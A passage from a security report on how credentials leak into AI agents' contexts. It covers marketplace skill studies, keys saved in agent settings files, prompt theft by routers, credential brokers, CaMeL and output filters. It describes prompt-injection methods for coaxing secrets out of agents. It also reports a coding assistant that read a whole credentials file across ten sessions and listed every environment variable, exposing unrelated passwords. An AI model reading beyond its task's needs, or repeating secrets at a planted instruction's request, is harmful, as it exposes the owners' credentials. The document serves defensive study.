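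Models also differ greatly in how often attacks succeed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in Gray Swan's independent tracker, 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An owner who copied Fiu's instructions but switched to a cheaper model could therefore get a very different result.

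More capable models aren't reliably more resistant to attack either. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak correlation, which could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. The developer's training methods seem to matter more, so an operator can't judge how well a model will protect a key from its general reputation.

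Even a low attack success rate doesn't make a model a security boundary, because an attacker can reword a request that the model refused. An operating system that denies access to a file does so however the request is worded. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, improved safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 to 1.4%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

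How much risk is acceptable depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. An owner can correct a mislabelled email, but once an assistant has sent out an API key, refusing later attacks doesn't undo the leak. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed.

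## How secrets enter an agent's context without an attacker

Irarrázaval knew which secret his email assistant had to protect and which file contained it, but most operators know less about what their agents have read. An agent picks up passwords and keys during ordinary work, when a script prints one or a configuration file contains secrets the task doesn't require. These are the first two stages, introduction and propagation, in the chain that Kenney and colleagues describe, and neither needs an attacker.

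### A study of 17,022 agent skills

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines such leaks in skills, the add-on packages that teach an agent a new task. A skill usually combines written instructions, in a file such as `SKILL.md`, with scripts. The harness puts the instructions into the context, and the model follows them and runs the scripts. Many harnesses run the scripts on the user's computer with the agent's permissions, so a script can read any environment variable or configuration file that the agent can.

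On 12 February 2026 the researchers copied the catalogue of SkillsMP, a marketplace for open-source skills, and drew a random tenth of its 170,226 entries. They narrowed the sample in four steps.

1. They searched for words and patterns associated with credentials, such as the prefixes that providers give their keys. This eliminated 8,343 skills.
2. They filtered the matches. In the instructions, a match had to occur near a verb such as "send" or "log", or near wording typical of prompt injection or of attempts to coax a key out of someone. In the code, it had to reach a function that prints, saves or transmits data. This left 3,156 skills.
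3. They ran each remaining skill in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and fake credentials that carried a marker for that skill. Each skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times with a planted instruction in the material it processed. In 1,427 cases something suspicious happened.
4. Three researchers compared the behaviour with the skill's documentation. They cleared 907 skills that had sent a credential only where the documentation said they would and where the task required it.

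That left 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. At that rate, the whole marketplace would have about 5,200. Chen and colleagues consider 83 of the 520 malicious, including one that advertised weather forecasts while its code sent the user's credentials file to an attacker. They attribute the leaks in the other 437 to careless developers.

| Class of leak in the 437 careless skills | What happens | Share of 1,371 issues | Skills affected |
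|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | A script prints or logs a credential | 73.5% | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | The developer publishes a credential in the code, documentation or settings | 18.2% | 107 |
| Insecure storage | A script passes a credential in a command's arguments or in a web address | 8.0% | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | A copy stays behind in a temporary file, a cache or the shell's history | 0.4% | 5 |

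Some skills belong in more than one row.

About 72% of the hardcoded cases had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that coding assistants spread the habit of hardcoding credentials, but they don't report how many skills without hardcoded credentials had the same signs. That share could also be high, because people who write skills for AI agents probably use AI to write most of them.

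The study calls 89.6% of the leaked credentials "immediately exploitable", meaning that 466 of the 520 skills leaked a credential while running. The credentials leaked in these runs were the researchers' own fakes. The other 54 skills had credentials in their published code that did not leak when the skills ran. The study does not count how many real keys still worked.

Chen and colleagues also write that the 466 skills leaked during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their classification. In that classification, 283 skills leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The remaining 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run, but leaked at least once when the researchers planted an instruction.

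The 3.1% figure is probably an underestimate for this marketplace. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it lost track of secrets once a script copied them into another variable. Each run also stopped after two minutes. However, the sandbox may have raised the figure by supplying every credential a skill expected, since a real user may not have set them all up.

### How a printed line reaches the model

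Developers often add a print statement to a script, for instance to check that a login worked, and forget to remove it. Usually only the developer running the script sees the printed value in the terminal, but when an agent runs it, the value enters the agent's context with the rest of the output.

A leftover debugging line that prints a token can undo the benefit of keeping the token in an environment variable. When the model starts the script, its context contains only the variable's name, but once the script prints the token, the model can repeat it.

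One of the skills in the study connected agents to Google Workspace and printed two tokens after logging in. The first gave access to the user's account, and the second could be used to get a new one when the first expired. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in their sandbox. They point out that an attacker could get the tokens without attacking the code, by asking the agent to show what the skill had printed.

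A scanner that searches published code for secrets would miss this fault, because the debugging line contains only a variable's name, and the token itself appears when the script runs. Chen and colleagues found that 397 of the 520 skills required an examiner to read the instructions and the code together. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's password to a function, and only the code would show where the function sends it.

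Developers also put secrets into files that the agent always reads. Radware's *The New .env* describes credentials in projects' instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`. A printed token may disappear from the context when the session ends, but the agent reloads the instruction file, including any password in it, at the start of the next session.

### Approved commands that kept their passwords

Claude Code asks the developer for permission before it runs a new kind of shell command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code records the approval in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, it creates this file at the first such approval. The security company Lakera explains that the record is the exact text of the command. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) notes that developers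 often log in to cloud services or call an API from the terminal. If the approved command includes a key, the key is saved in the file.

The model normally writes the command that the developer approves, so a password in the file had usually been in the model's context already. The file is a lasting record of that password.

In November 2026 the application security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 of these files published on GitHub, in 103,617 repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. The files contained 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories, or about 2% of the total. Service tokens, database passwords and keys for AI models were the most common, and dozens were administrator logins for servers. One secret was the owner's password to a database of medical records. Most of the repositories belonged to individuals, but Apiiro also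 counted 63 affected organisations.

Lakera had found the same file in npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, in research published by April. TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages included the file, and that 33 of the files, in 30 packages, contained live credentials. That is about one file in 13, a much higher share than Apiiro found, but Lakera's sample was small and the two companies may have counted different things as secrets.

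Anthropic had tried to prevent this by making Claude Code add the file to a list of files that Git, the program that tracks changes to code, leaves out of the repository. The list is in the developer's personal Git settings. Apiiro objects that it stays on that developer's machine, so it doesn't protect copies of the project elsewhere. The list also has no effect on a file that somebody has already committed.

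Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the tool automatically excludes the file when it creates it, so people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand. That explanation looks incomplete, because Apiiro found Claude listed as co-author of the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets. (Cybernews does not explain why this count covers 1,105 repositories instead of 1,994.) The co-author lines suggest that Claude often took part in the commit, though they don't show who decided to include the file. Cherny said his team was looking into ways to prevent the problem, and recommended a newer automatic mode that doesn't depend on lists of approved commands.

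Two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, missed many of the secrets. They search mainly for the format of a key, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string. A database password typed into a command can be an ordinary word, recognisable as a password only because it follows a certain option. A security specialist quoted by TechTalks gives another explanation, that AI tools have created new places for secrets which existing scanners were not built to check. Both explanations can be true, but a scanner that checks those places will still have trouble recognising a password that looks like a word.

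GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It warns against blaming the tool for the difference.

Malware can collect a settings file even if the file never leaves the developer's computer. The agent can also open the file in a later session, which brings a password from a command the developer approved months ago back into the context. Apiiro also found secrets in saved conversations, agents' memory files and deployment notes.

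### One credentials file, read in ten sessions

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* relays a case observed by NordLayer, which sells network security and a tool for monitoring AI use. A quality assurance engineer had asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to some software. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file to get an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The assistant read far more than it needed, because the same file also contained production passwords, a token for the company's personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

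The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service. Later it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it listed all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed more credentials. It then wrote that it had "leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing them.

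This is one vendor's account of one case, and the vendor sells the product that detected it. TechRadar does not report that anyone misused the passwords. Still, neither the engineer nor the assistant had to do anything unusual for this to happen. Opening a file is the simplest way to get one value out of it, and an assistant that doesn't remember the previous session will open the file again. If the GitLab token had been in its own file, the ten sessions would have exposed only that credential.

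### What happened to secrets in nearly two million prompts

A secret in the context also leaves the operator's computer, unless the model runs there. The provider's servers receive it with the rest of the prompt, and other companies may handle it on the way. Many developers use a router, which offers many models through one address and passes each request to one of several hosting companies. Some hosts resell another company's service.

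Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts on these routes. His team sent nearly two million prompts containing canary credentials, fake secrets whose use reveals a leak. Each request contained a one-time web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore sent each secret only once, to one provider, so he could trace any use of it to the original request. Dragos published the results on 19 November.

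Attackers had obtained prompts from at least three hosting providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the worst case they stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. UA.News adds that they looked for stored files and more secrets, tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense, and created their own user accounts so they could return. One provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them, so Moore concludes that the attackers were copying prompts as they entered the provider's systems.

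Some resellers also kept customers' prompts, which required only the ordinary logging functions of the marketplace where they sold access. Moore sent identical requests containing secrets to the same model through different resellers and found that people used the secrets only when the requests had gone through certain resellers.

His third finding is that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked for no data collection or zero retention, settings that are supposed to stop companies from keeping prompts. Requests sent through some American hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* mentions that somebody in China opened one link 24 days after Moore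 sent it. A visit to a link is weaker evidence of harm than the use of a stolen key, since an automated system may open every address it finds. But to open the link, the system must have had the text of the prompt, or at least the link itself.

OpenRouter, a large router, has since dropped three providers. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter also stopped offering zero retention through 125 provider connections, some as a precaution, until they pass a check. OpenRouter says nobody breached its own systems.

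A couple of hundred keys were stolen in nearly two million prompts, or about one in 10,000. This average is a poor estimate of any one customer's risk because the thefts happened at a few providers, whose customers faced a much higher risk than those of careful providers. A canary also reveals a theft only when somebody uses the stolen key. The experiment does not show that every provider leaks. Moore advises people who can't run a model themselves to buy directly from a major provider.

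Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* summarises a separate test of 28 paid and 400 free routers, many of them from online marketplaces and public forums. Seventeen of the free routers used an AWS canary key after it passed through them. Nine routers, eight of them free, replaced the model's tool call with a command or software package of the attacker's choosing, which lets an attacker control the agent without manipulating the model.

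An operator therefore can't assume that a secret in a prompt is still private, even if the agent never repeats it and the user deletes the conversation. A long session increases the risk, because the harness resends the secret with every request and a router may choose a different host each time. Network Security Magazine advises anyone who has sent secrets through third-party hosts since July to replace those secrets.

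### What this gives an attacker who prompts the agent later

Rich Harang of Nvidia said at a security conference in August 2025 that "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it", as quoted in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). He overstates it a little, since a model can refuse, as Fiu did thousands of times. But an attacker has several fewer obstacles to overcome when the key is already in the context.

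Once a secret is in the agent's context, an attacker doesn't have to get the agent to open a credentials file, a request that the assistant in Infinum's test refused. The agent doesn't need a shell either. Restricting its tools, the defence that did well in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues, can't remove a token that an earlier step has printed. The attacker can also make a request that sounds harmless, such as asking for the full output of the last command to help with a bug report. The model then has to notice by itself that one string in a long log is a password.

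The 237 skills that leaked mainly under attack are some evidence that planted text makes a difference. However, Chen and colleagues required only one leak in three runs when they had planted an instruction, compared with two in three when they had not, so chance may account for part of the gap.

An attacker can get a secret this way only if the attacker's text and the secret are in the same context. A stranger whose message starts a new session can't get what a script printed in an earlier one, unless a copy survives in a memory file, an instruction file or a stored command. In NordLayer's case, both could have been in the same context, because the assistant read the production passwords in the same sessions in which it reviewed other people's code. An instruction hidden in that code would only have had to make the assistant repeat the passwords.

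## Keeping the key out of the agent's reach

An agent can't repeat a key it has never been able to read. A credential broker can keep most API keys hidden from the agent. It is a trusted, separate program that adds the key to a request after the request has left the agent's process. The agent still gets the data it requested, such as bug reports or calendar entries, but the key never enters its context, its environment or the files it can open.

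### One request through a broker

The agent from the start of this report, which had to list the open bug reports in a private GitHub repository, could work this way. Its developer gives the GitHub token to the broker and registers a connection called `github`, which is valid only for GitHub's API address.

1. The agent writes a request for the bug reports and names the connection. The request contains no token because the agent has none.
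2. The request goes to the broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox.
3. The broker compares the request's destination with the address on record for the connection. If the agent has asked for some other site, the broker refuses the request or forwards it without the token. Because of this destination binding, the token goes only to the service that issued it.
4. The broker adds the token to the authorization header and sends the request to GitHub.
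5. GitHub checks the token and answers, and the broker passes the answer to the agent.

In the earlier version of this call, the shell put the token into the agent's command, which could have printed it or sent it elsewhere. With a broker, the command's request contains no token, so even verbose mode can't print the token.

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue in *CapSeal* that environment variables are a weak safeguard because the agent can both use and reveal the same credential. Yet many agent frameworks tell developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

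A secrets manager is a safer place to store keys, but many release a key to any program that requests it with the right permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault lets an agent retrieve secrets by presenting a cryptographic proof of its identity, without a separate password. This keeps other programs from fetching the agent's keys. It doesn't help against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can still prove its identity.

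| Arrangement | Where the key is when the agent makes a request | Can a hijacked agent use the key? | Can it reveal the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | In the agent's process | Yes | Yes |
| Secrets manager that returns the key | In the agent's process, once fetched | Yes | Yes |
| Credential broker | In the broker | Yes, at the registered address | Only if something sends the key back |

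The product's name is no guide to which arrangement a buyer is getting. Corvic's Security Vault, which Kenney and colleagues tested, is a broker.

### Sixteen probes of Corvic's vault

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, in their own account on their employer's platform. Their paper lists four properties that the vault should have:

- code in the agent's sandbox can't read the credential;
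- the vault attaches the credential only to requests for the registered address;
- the sandbox has no cloud identity of its own, which an attacker could use instead of the vault's credentials;
- administrators manage all connections centrally, and the agent sees only descriptions of them.

In each experiment, the researchers gave the sandbox one connection and ran a fixed set of probes whose expected results they had decided in advance. The positive control was an authenticated call to the registered service, which had to succeed. For the negative controls, they called echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, and an unrelated service that requires a login. The echoed requests had to contain no credential, and the unrelated service had to return an error saying that the login was missing. A sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing to an echo service, so the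 negative controls mean little unless the positive control succeeds.

With a GitHub connection, the code requested the name of the account it was using and got a valid answer. It had supplied no token, and the request it had prepared contained no authorization header, so the vault must have added the token later. Two echo services returned no token, and OpenAI's API returned a missing-login error.

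The other experiment used a connection to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and included most of the searches for exposed keys. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a credential, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Three echo services returned no token. The researchers also tried the internal addresses where machines on Google's and Amazon's clouds can request credentials, and both attempts timed out. Across the two experiments, all 16 probes had the expected security outcome.

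The FRED connection didn't work, however, because FRED requires the key as a parameter in the web address and somebody had configured the vault to put it in the authorization header. FRED reported that the key was missing. The vault failed closed, so the mistake leaked nothing. But a developer whose connection doesn't work may be tempted to paste the key into the code instead, where the vault no longer protects it.

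The perfect score apparently includes the successful GitHub call but not the failed FRED call, since the researchers scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure. The failure also weakens part of the FRED experiment. Without a successful call, there is no proof that the vault was attaching the key to anything, so not finding the key at the echo services is less informative. The searches of the environment and the files are less affected, since they don't depend on a working connection. The GitHub experiment, where the call succeeded, is better evidence that the vault sends a key only to the registered address.

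None of the probes covered central management, the last of the four properties. The researchers looked for keys in familiar formats and could have missed one in an unusual format. They also didn't test redirects, in which a service answers a request by pointing to another address. A broker that checks only the original address might follow the redirect and send the key to the new one. The tests also left out DNS rebinding, which Oasis used against Paperclip, and registered services that turn hostile.

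Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that 16 probes are too few to estimate how often the vault would fail. The probes are a more convincing test of whether an agent could read the key, because they ran code inside the sandbox, as an attacker who already controlled what the agent runs could. The email challenge's results depended instead on how persuasive the participants were. No one ran a prompt injection benchmark against an agent that used the vault, so the experiments don't measure how often a hijacked agent would misuse its connections. The researchers call such a test the most valuable extension of their work.

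### Placeholder keys

Many programs won't start unless their environment contains a key. A broker can give them a placeholder, a worthless string that it replaces with the real key in outgoing requests.

Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in isolation on a developer's computer, keep the real keys outside the sandbox. Inside, the agent sees a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. A proxy on the computer intercepts each request, looks up the matching key and overwrites the authorization header, but only for domains that belong to the service. An Anthropic key, for instance, goes to four Anthropic domains. Before a third-party add-on can use a credential, the developer has to approve the domains that may receive it. If nobody is present to approve them, the sandbox starts without the credential.

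Some programs also check the format of a key. For these, the developer can register a custom secret with its own placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key wherever it appears in a designated header of a request to an approved host. The proxy does not change the body of the request. An agent can write to many of the services it uses, so if the proxy also replaced placeholders in the body, a planted instruction could make the agent post its placeholder as a public comment, and the proxy would publish the real key.

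Anthropic explains in its guide to deploying agents securely that an ordinary proxy only passes encrypted traffic along. A proxy acting as a broker must decrypt each request, add the key and encrypt the request again, and the agent's environment must trust a certificate from the proxy. Some programs also ignore the usual proxy settings. An operator can avoid these complications by giving the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself.

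Claude Code can also mask credentials from the shell commands it runs, but its user has to set this up. According to Anthropic, the sandbox for these commands is off by default. Once it is on, commands can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, until the user lists which credentials to block or mask. The user should also list the hosts that may receive each masked credential. Otherwise the proxy will supply the real value to every host the sandbox can reach.

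The sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude's built-in tool for reading files runs outside it under separate permission rules. A key hidden from every command can therefore still enter the context if Claude opens the file directly. On Linux, the user can also mask only the part of a file that matches a pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, the whole file stays readable by default, so Anthropic recommends blocking the file if the pattern might miss the secret.

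The online version of Claude Code hides the GitHub token from the agent and also limits where the agent can push code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a cloud sandbox that contains no GitHub token, only a limited credential for Anthropic's own proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks that credential and the contents of the operation, including whether the code is going to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A hijacked agent can't take the token or push to the project's main branch unless the user has configured that branch.

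### What a hijacked agent can still do

#### Use the connection

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker that runs beside each agent in a healthcare company and holds all of that agent's keys. An attacker who takes over the agent doesn't get the keys, but can send requests through the broker, which will authenticate them. The agent is then a confused deputy, which the attacker can use for as long as he controls it.

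At METR, a broker would have kept the intruder from taking the key only if it ran on a different machine, because the intruder had a command line on the researcher's server. In Guan's attack on Claude's security reviewer, a broker outside the runner would have protected the Anthropic key, but the agent could still have posted a comment of Guan's choosing.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats with and without a vault, multiplying each threat's likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. The right-hand column compares their scores with what the experiments covered.

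| Threat | Score without a vault | Score with a vault | Did the probes test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 | No |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 | No |
| Key sent to the wrong address | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Key found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| Over-privileged connection | 20 | 15 | No |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 | No |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 | No |
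| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 | One case, by accident |

These scores are judgments by the vendor's staff. They are useful for ranking the threats, but a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean the risk has halved. Some scores also depend on more than the vault. A vault can't stop a user from pasting a key into a chat, so the 4 in the first row is valid only if people use the connection instead or other software blocks the paste.

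The over-privileged connection has the highest remaining score, which seems right. A broker will attach a token whether it can delete repositories or only read them, so the token's scope matters as much as it did without a broker.

#### Get data out through an approved service

A service can send a key back to the agent, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For custom secrets, Docker's proxy searches each response for the key and masks it. The proxy recognises the key in its original form and in three common encodings, but Docker warns that it can't guarantee the masking. The proxy could miss a key that a service splits across two fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages.

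Some services also let an authenticated caller create a new key, which they return in the response. A broker that protects only the keys it already holds would pass the new one to the agent. Docker covers one such case, the sign-in exchange that issues access tokens, by giving the sandbox a placeholder instead of the new token. Add-ons can turn this protection off.

Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on its proxy's approved list, and a broad entry such as `github.com` includes many places where an attacker can read what the agent writes. This doesn't expose the broker's own keys, but it can expose anything else the agent has read. The assistant that NordLayer observed had found production passwords in a configuration file. A broker for its GitLab token would have removed the reason to open that file, but if the assistant had opened it anyway, the passwords would have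 been just as exposed.

#### Attack the broker

A broker holds every key in one place, as did the Hugging Face store that an intruder accessed in 2024. An operator therefore has to protect the broker better than it protects any single agent, and an agent with a shell may be able to attack the broker from inside.

Docker can obtain a key by running a command on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox. Docker tells developers to keep the command's files out of any folder the agent can write to. Otherwise a hijacked agent could replace them, and the computer would run the attacker's version with access to the real keys. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with masking rules, which determine where the proxy sends a credential. Claude Code ignores such rules in a project's settings files, so a malicious repository can't make the proxy send the user's token to an attacker.

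A broker on the same machine also has to identify which program is calling it. If it accepts every local request, any program on that machine can use its connections. The assumption that local requests can be trusted also failed in OpenClaw's trusted-proxy mode.

### Authorising the action outside the model

A broker that checks only the destination can't distinguish a request to list bug reports from a request to delete the repository, because both go to the same address with the same token. Something other than the model should decide which requests the agent may make, since an attacker may be steering the model.

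Kenney and colleagues recommend fixed rules that software enforces before each request. The rules can cover the type of operation, the exact path, the volume of data and the rights of the user who gave the task. A person should approve transfers, deletions and publication. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a standard along these lines. Under it, keys stay in hardware, and the owner signs a limited mandate for the agent and can approve individual actions from another device.

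Such rules are easy to write if the operator can list the permitted actions in advance, but harder for an assistant that may email anyone, because whether an email is acceptable depends on where the address and the contents came from. A broker that receives only the finished request can't check that.

#### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps track of this. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, having seen "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution in the previous two and a half years. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains its design, which develops an earlier idea of Willison's. Suppose a user asks the agent to read the newest bug report and email a summary to Dana.

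1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the report, has it summarised and emails the summary to Dana.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the report in a variable, and the planning model never sees the text.
3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. If the report contains a planted instruction, it may distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.
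4. Before each tool call, the interpreter consults a security policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes such a policy as a function that receives the call, its arguments and a record of where each value came from and who may read it. The function then allows or denies the call.

The fixed program prevents the attacker from adding an action, and the policies limit where each piece of data can go. The interpreter enforces these policies without relying on a model to recognise the attack. For example, if a policy allowed only the owner to read the contents of a credentials file, the interpreter would block an attempt to email them to a stranger, even if the planning model had written that step into the program.

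Kenney and colleagues see their vault as complementary to CaMeL. The vault limits which services a call can authenticate to, and CaMeL limits which calls the agent makes.

#### Reported security and cost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools and encounters planted instructions meant to divert it. CaMeL's developers reported that, with GPT-4o, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 53.6% of its ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), who relay these results in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, couldn't fully reproduce them. When they tested an undefended agent, it completed 83.0% of its ordinary tasks, but 57.7% of attacks on it succeeded.

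Later tests found CaMeL similarly secure, but agents using it completed a smaller share of their tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports that no attacks succeeded and that the agent completed about 30% of tasks. Both papers propose a competing defence, so their authors had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best result.

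*MetaPermit* (2026) attributes much of CaMeL's low attack rate in its tests to runs that blocked the attack without finishing the task. In 4,706 of these 5,581 runs, the agent made at most two tool calls. CaMeL requires the planning model to write one complete, valid program, and the model used in the tests often failed to. The paper treats its figures as CaMeL's performance without adjusting for that model.

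The policies seem to account for many of the tasks that CaMeL fails to complete. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested four recent models on 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with policies and 13 to 17 without them.

Turning the policies off is risky, however. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model without policies, and none succeeded with them. The separation between the two models also failed in a task that required the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, so the attacker could choose the agent's actions.

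CaMeL without policies did much better in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who used a version of AgentDojo where several agents share the work. It reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks probably explain the difference from the other result, since a fixed program is enough to stop an attack that needs an extra step. AgentDojo's attacks are also fairly weak, so CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it than its score. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues reached 0% with a simple filter, then concluded that the field needs harder benchmarks.

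That design protects one agent at a time. In every attack that still succeeded in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another. The receiving agent treated the whole message as its user's request and based its plan on it. When the researchers made the agents pass untrusted text separately from the instructions, no attack succeeded.

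CaMeL also makes an agent use more tokens. *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, reports 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without a defence. In *AgentSys*'s tests, an agent with CaMeL used more than seven times as many tokens as an undefended one.

The loss of useful work may shrink as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Better models can anticipate more of what might happen, though not all of it.

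This makes CaMeL more suitable for an agent that sorts invoices than for one that writes code, since a coding agent has to read each error message before choosing its next step. The operator of a coding agent will more likely use a broker with a few fixed rules, such as Anthropic's check on the branch. These rules would stop a hijacked agent from overwriting the main branch, but it could still push malicious code to the branch it is allowed to use, and a person would have to notice that code before merging it.

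## Filtering outputs and detecting leaks

A credential broker can't hide a password that the agent comes across in a file or in a script's output. To protect secrets like these, an operator can search the text going into and out of the agent, and mask, block or report anything that looks like a credential.

### Where the filters sit

The simplest filter looks for the format of a key, such as a provider's prefix. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 provider formats that GitHub looks for in repositories. GitHub also looks for private keys and database addresses that contain passwords, and it uses a model to find ordinary passwords, which have no format. Format matching can find keys that the operator didn't know about, but it misses many others, as Apiiro found with the passwords in Claude Code's settings files.

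An exact-match filter searches for strings from a list of the secrets in use. It can recognise a password that looks like an ordinary word, but only if the password is on the list. GitHub mostly uses this method to mask secrets in workflow logs and warns that the masking "is not guaranteed". If an unmasked secret reaches a log, GitHub tells maintainers to delete the log and replace the secret. Both kinds of matching can miss a secret that the agent transforms or discloses gradually.

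A filter can also mask secrets in a program's output before it reaches the model. OpenHands' *Secret Registry*, part of an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, supplies a registered secret to a shell command that refers to it and masks the value in the command's output. If the command prints its token in verbose mode, the model receives only the mask. Most of the leaks that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills happened because a script printed a credential. The registry prevents this kind of accident if the credential is registered.

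Operators can also mask text on its way to the model provider. LiteLLM's *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)* describes a filter in a gateway that passes requests from many applications to model providers. The filter masks keys in users' messages, tool calls and tool results. Two of its detectors look for strings that seem random, so they could also match harmless text such as file checksums. The guide explains how to choose detectors in case developers complain that the filter makes the model's answers worse.

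A filter on the network covers many programs at once, but *SlotGuard* (2026) points out that such a filter receives only the finished requests to the provider. Unlike a filter inside the harness, it can't easily restore a masked value when a tool on the user's computer needs it. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes masking secrets later, just before a monitoring service stores its record of the agent's work. This keeps the secret out of the stored record, but the model has already received it.

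Finally, an operator can allow an agent to reach only approved sites, as GitHub does with Copilot's firewall. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub says the firewall covers only programs the agent starts through its shell tool, and "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

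GitHub's Agentic Workflows combine several of these filters. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run goes through these stages:

1. While the agent works, a firewall limits the sites it can contact. The agent can read from GitHub, but its comments and pull requests go into a buffer.
2. When the agent finishes, a program searches its working files for the exact values of the workflow's secrets. It replaces each one with its first three characters and a row of asterisks.
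3. A second model, which has no permission to write, examines the buffered material for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, GitHub publishes nothing.
4. Otherwise, separate jobs check the remaining material and publish it. The maintainers can limit the type and number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run.

The output is buffered so that the filters run before anyone outside can read it. The second model is a weaker safeguard than the fixed rules because an attacker who has influenced the text it reads can try to mislead it too. GitHub also excludes covert channels, hidden ways of sending data, from the attacks the design is meant to stop.

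### Detecting a leak before the model answers

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, try to detect theft without relying only on the wording of the output. Their prototype combines three monitors. The first examines the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The second checks for canary credentials, and the third keeps a running total of how much a conversation has revealed.

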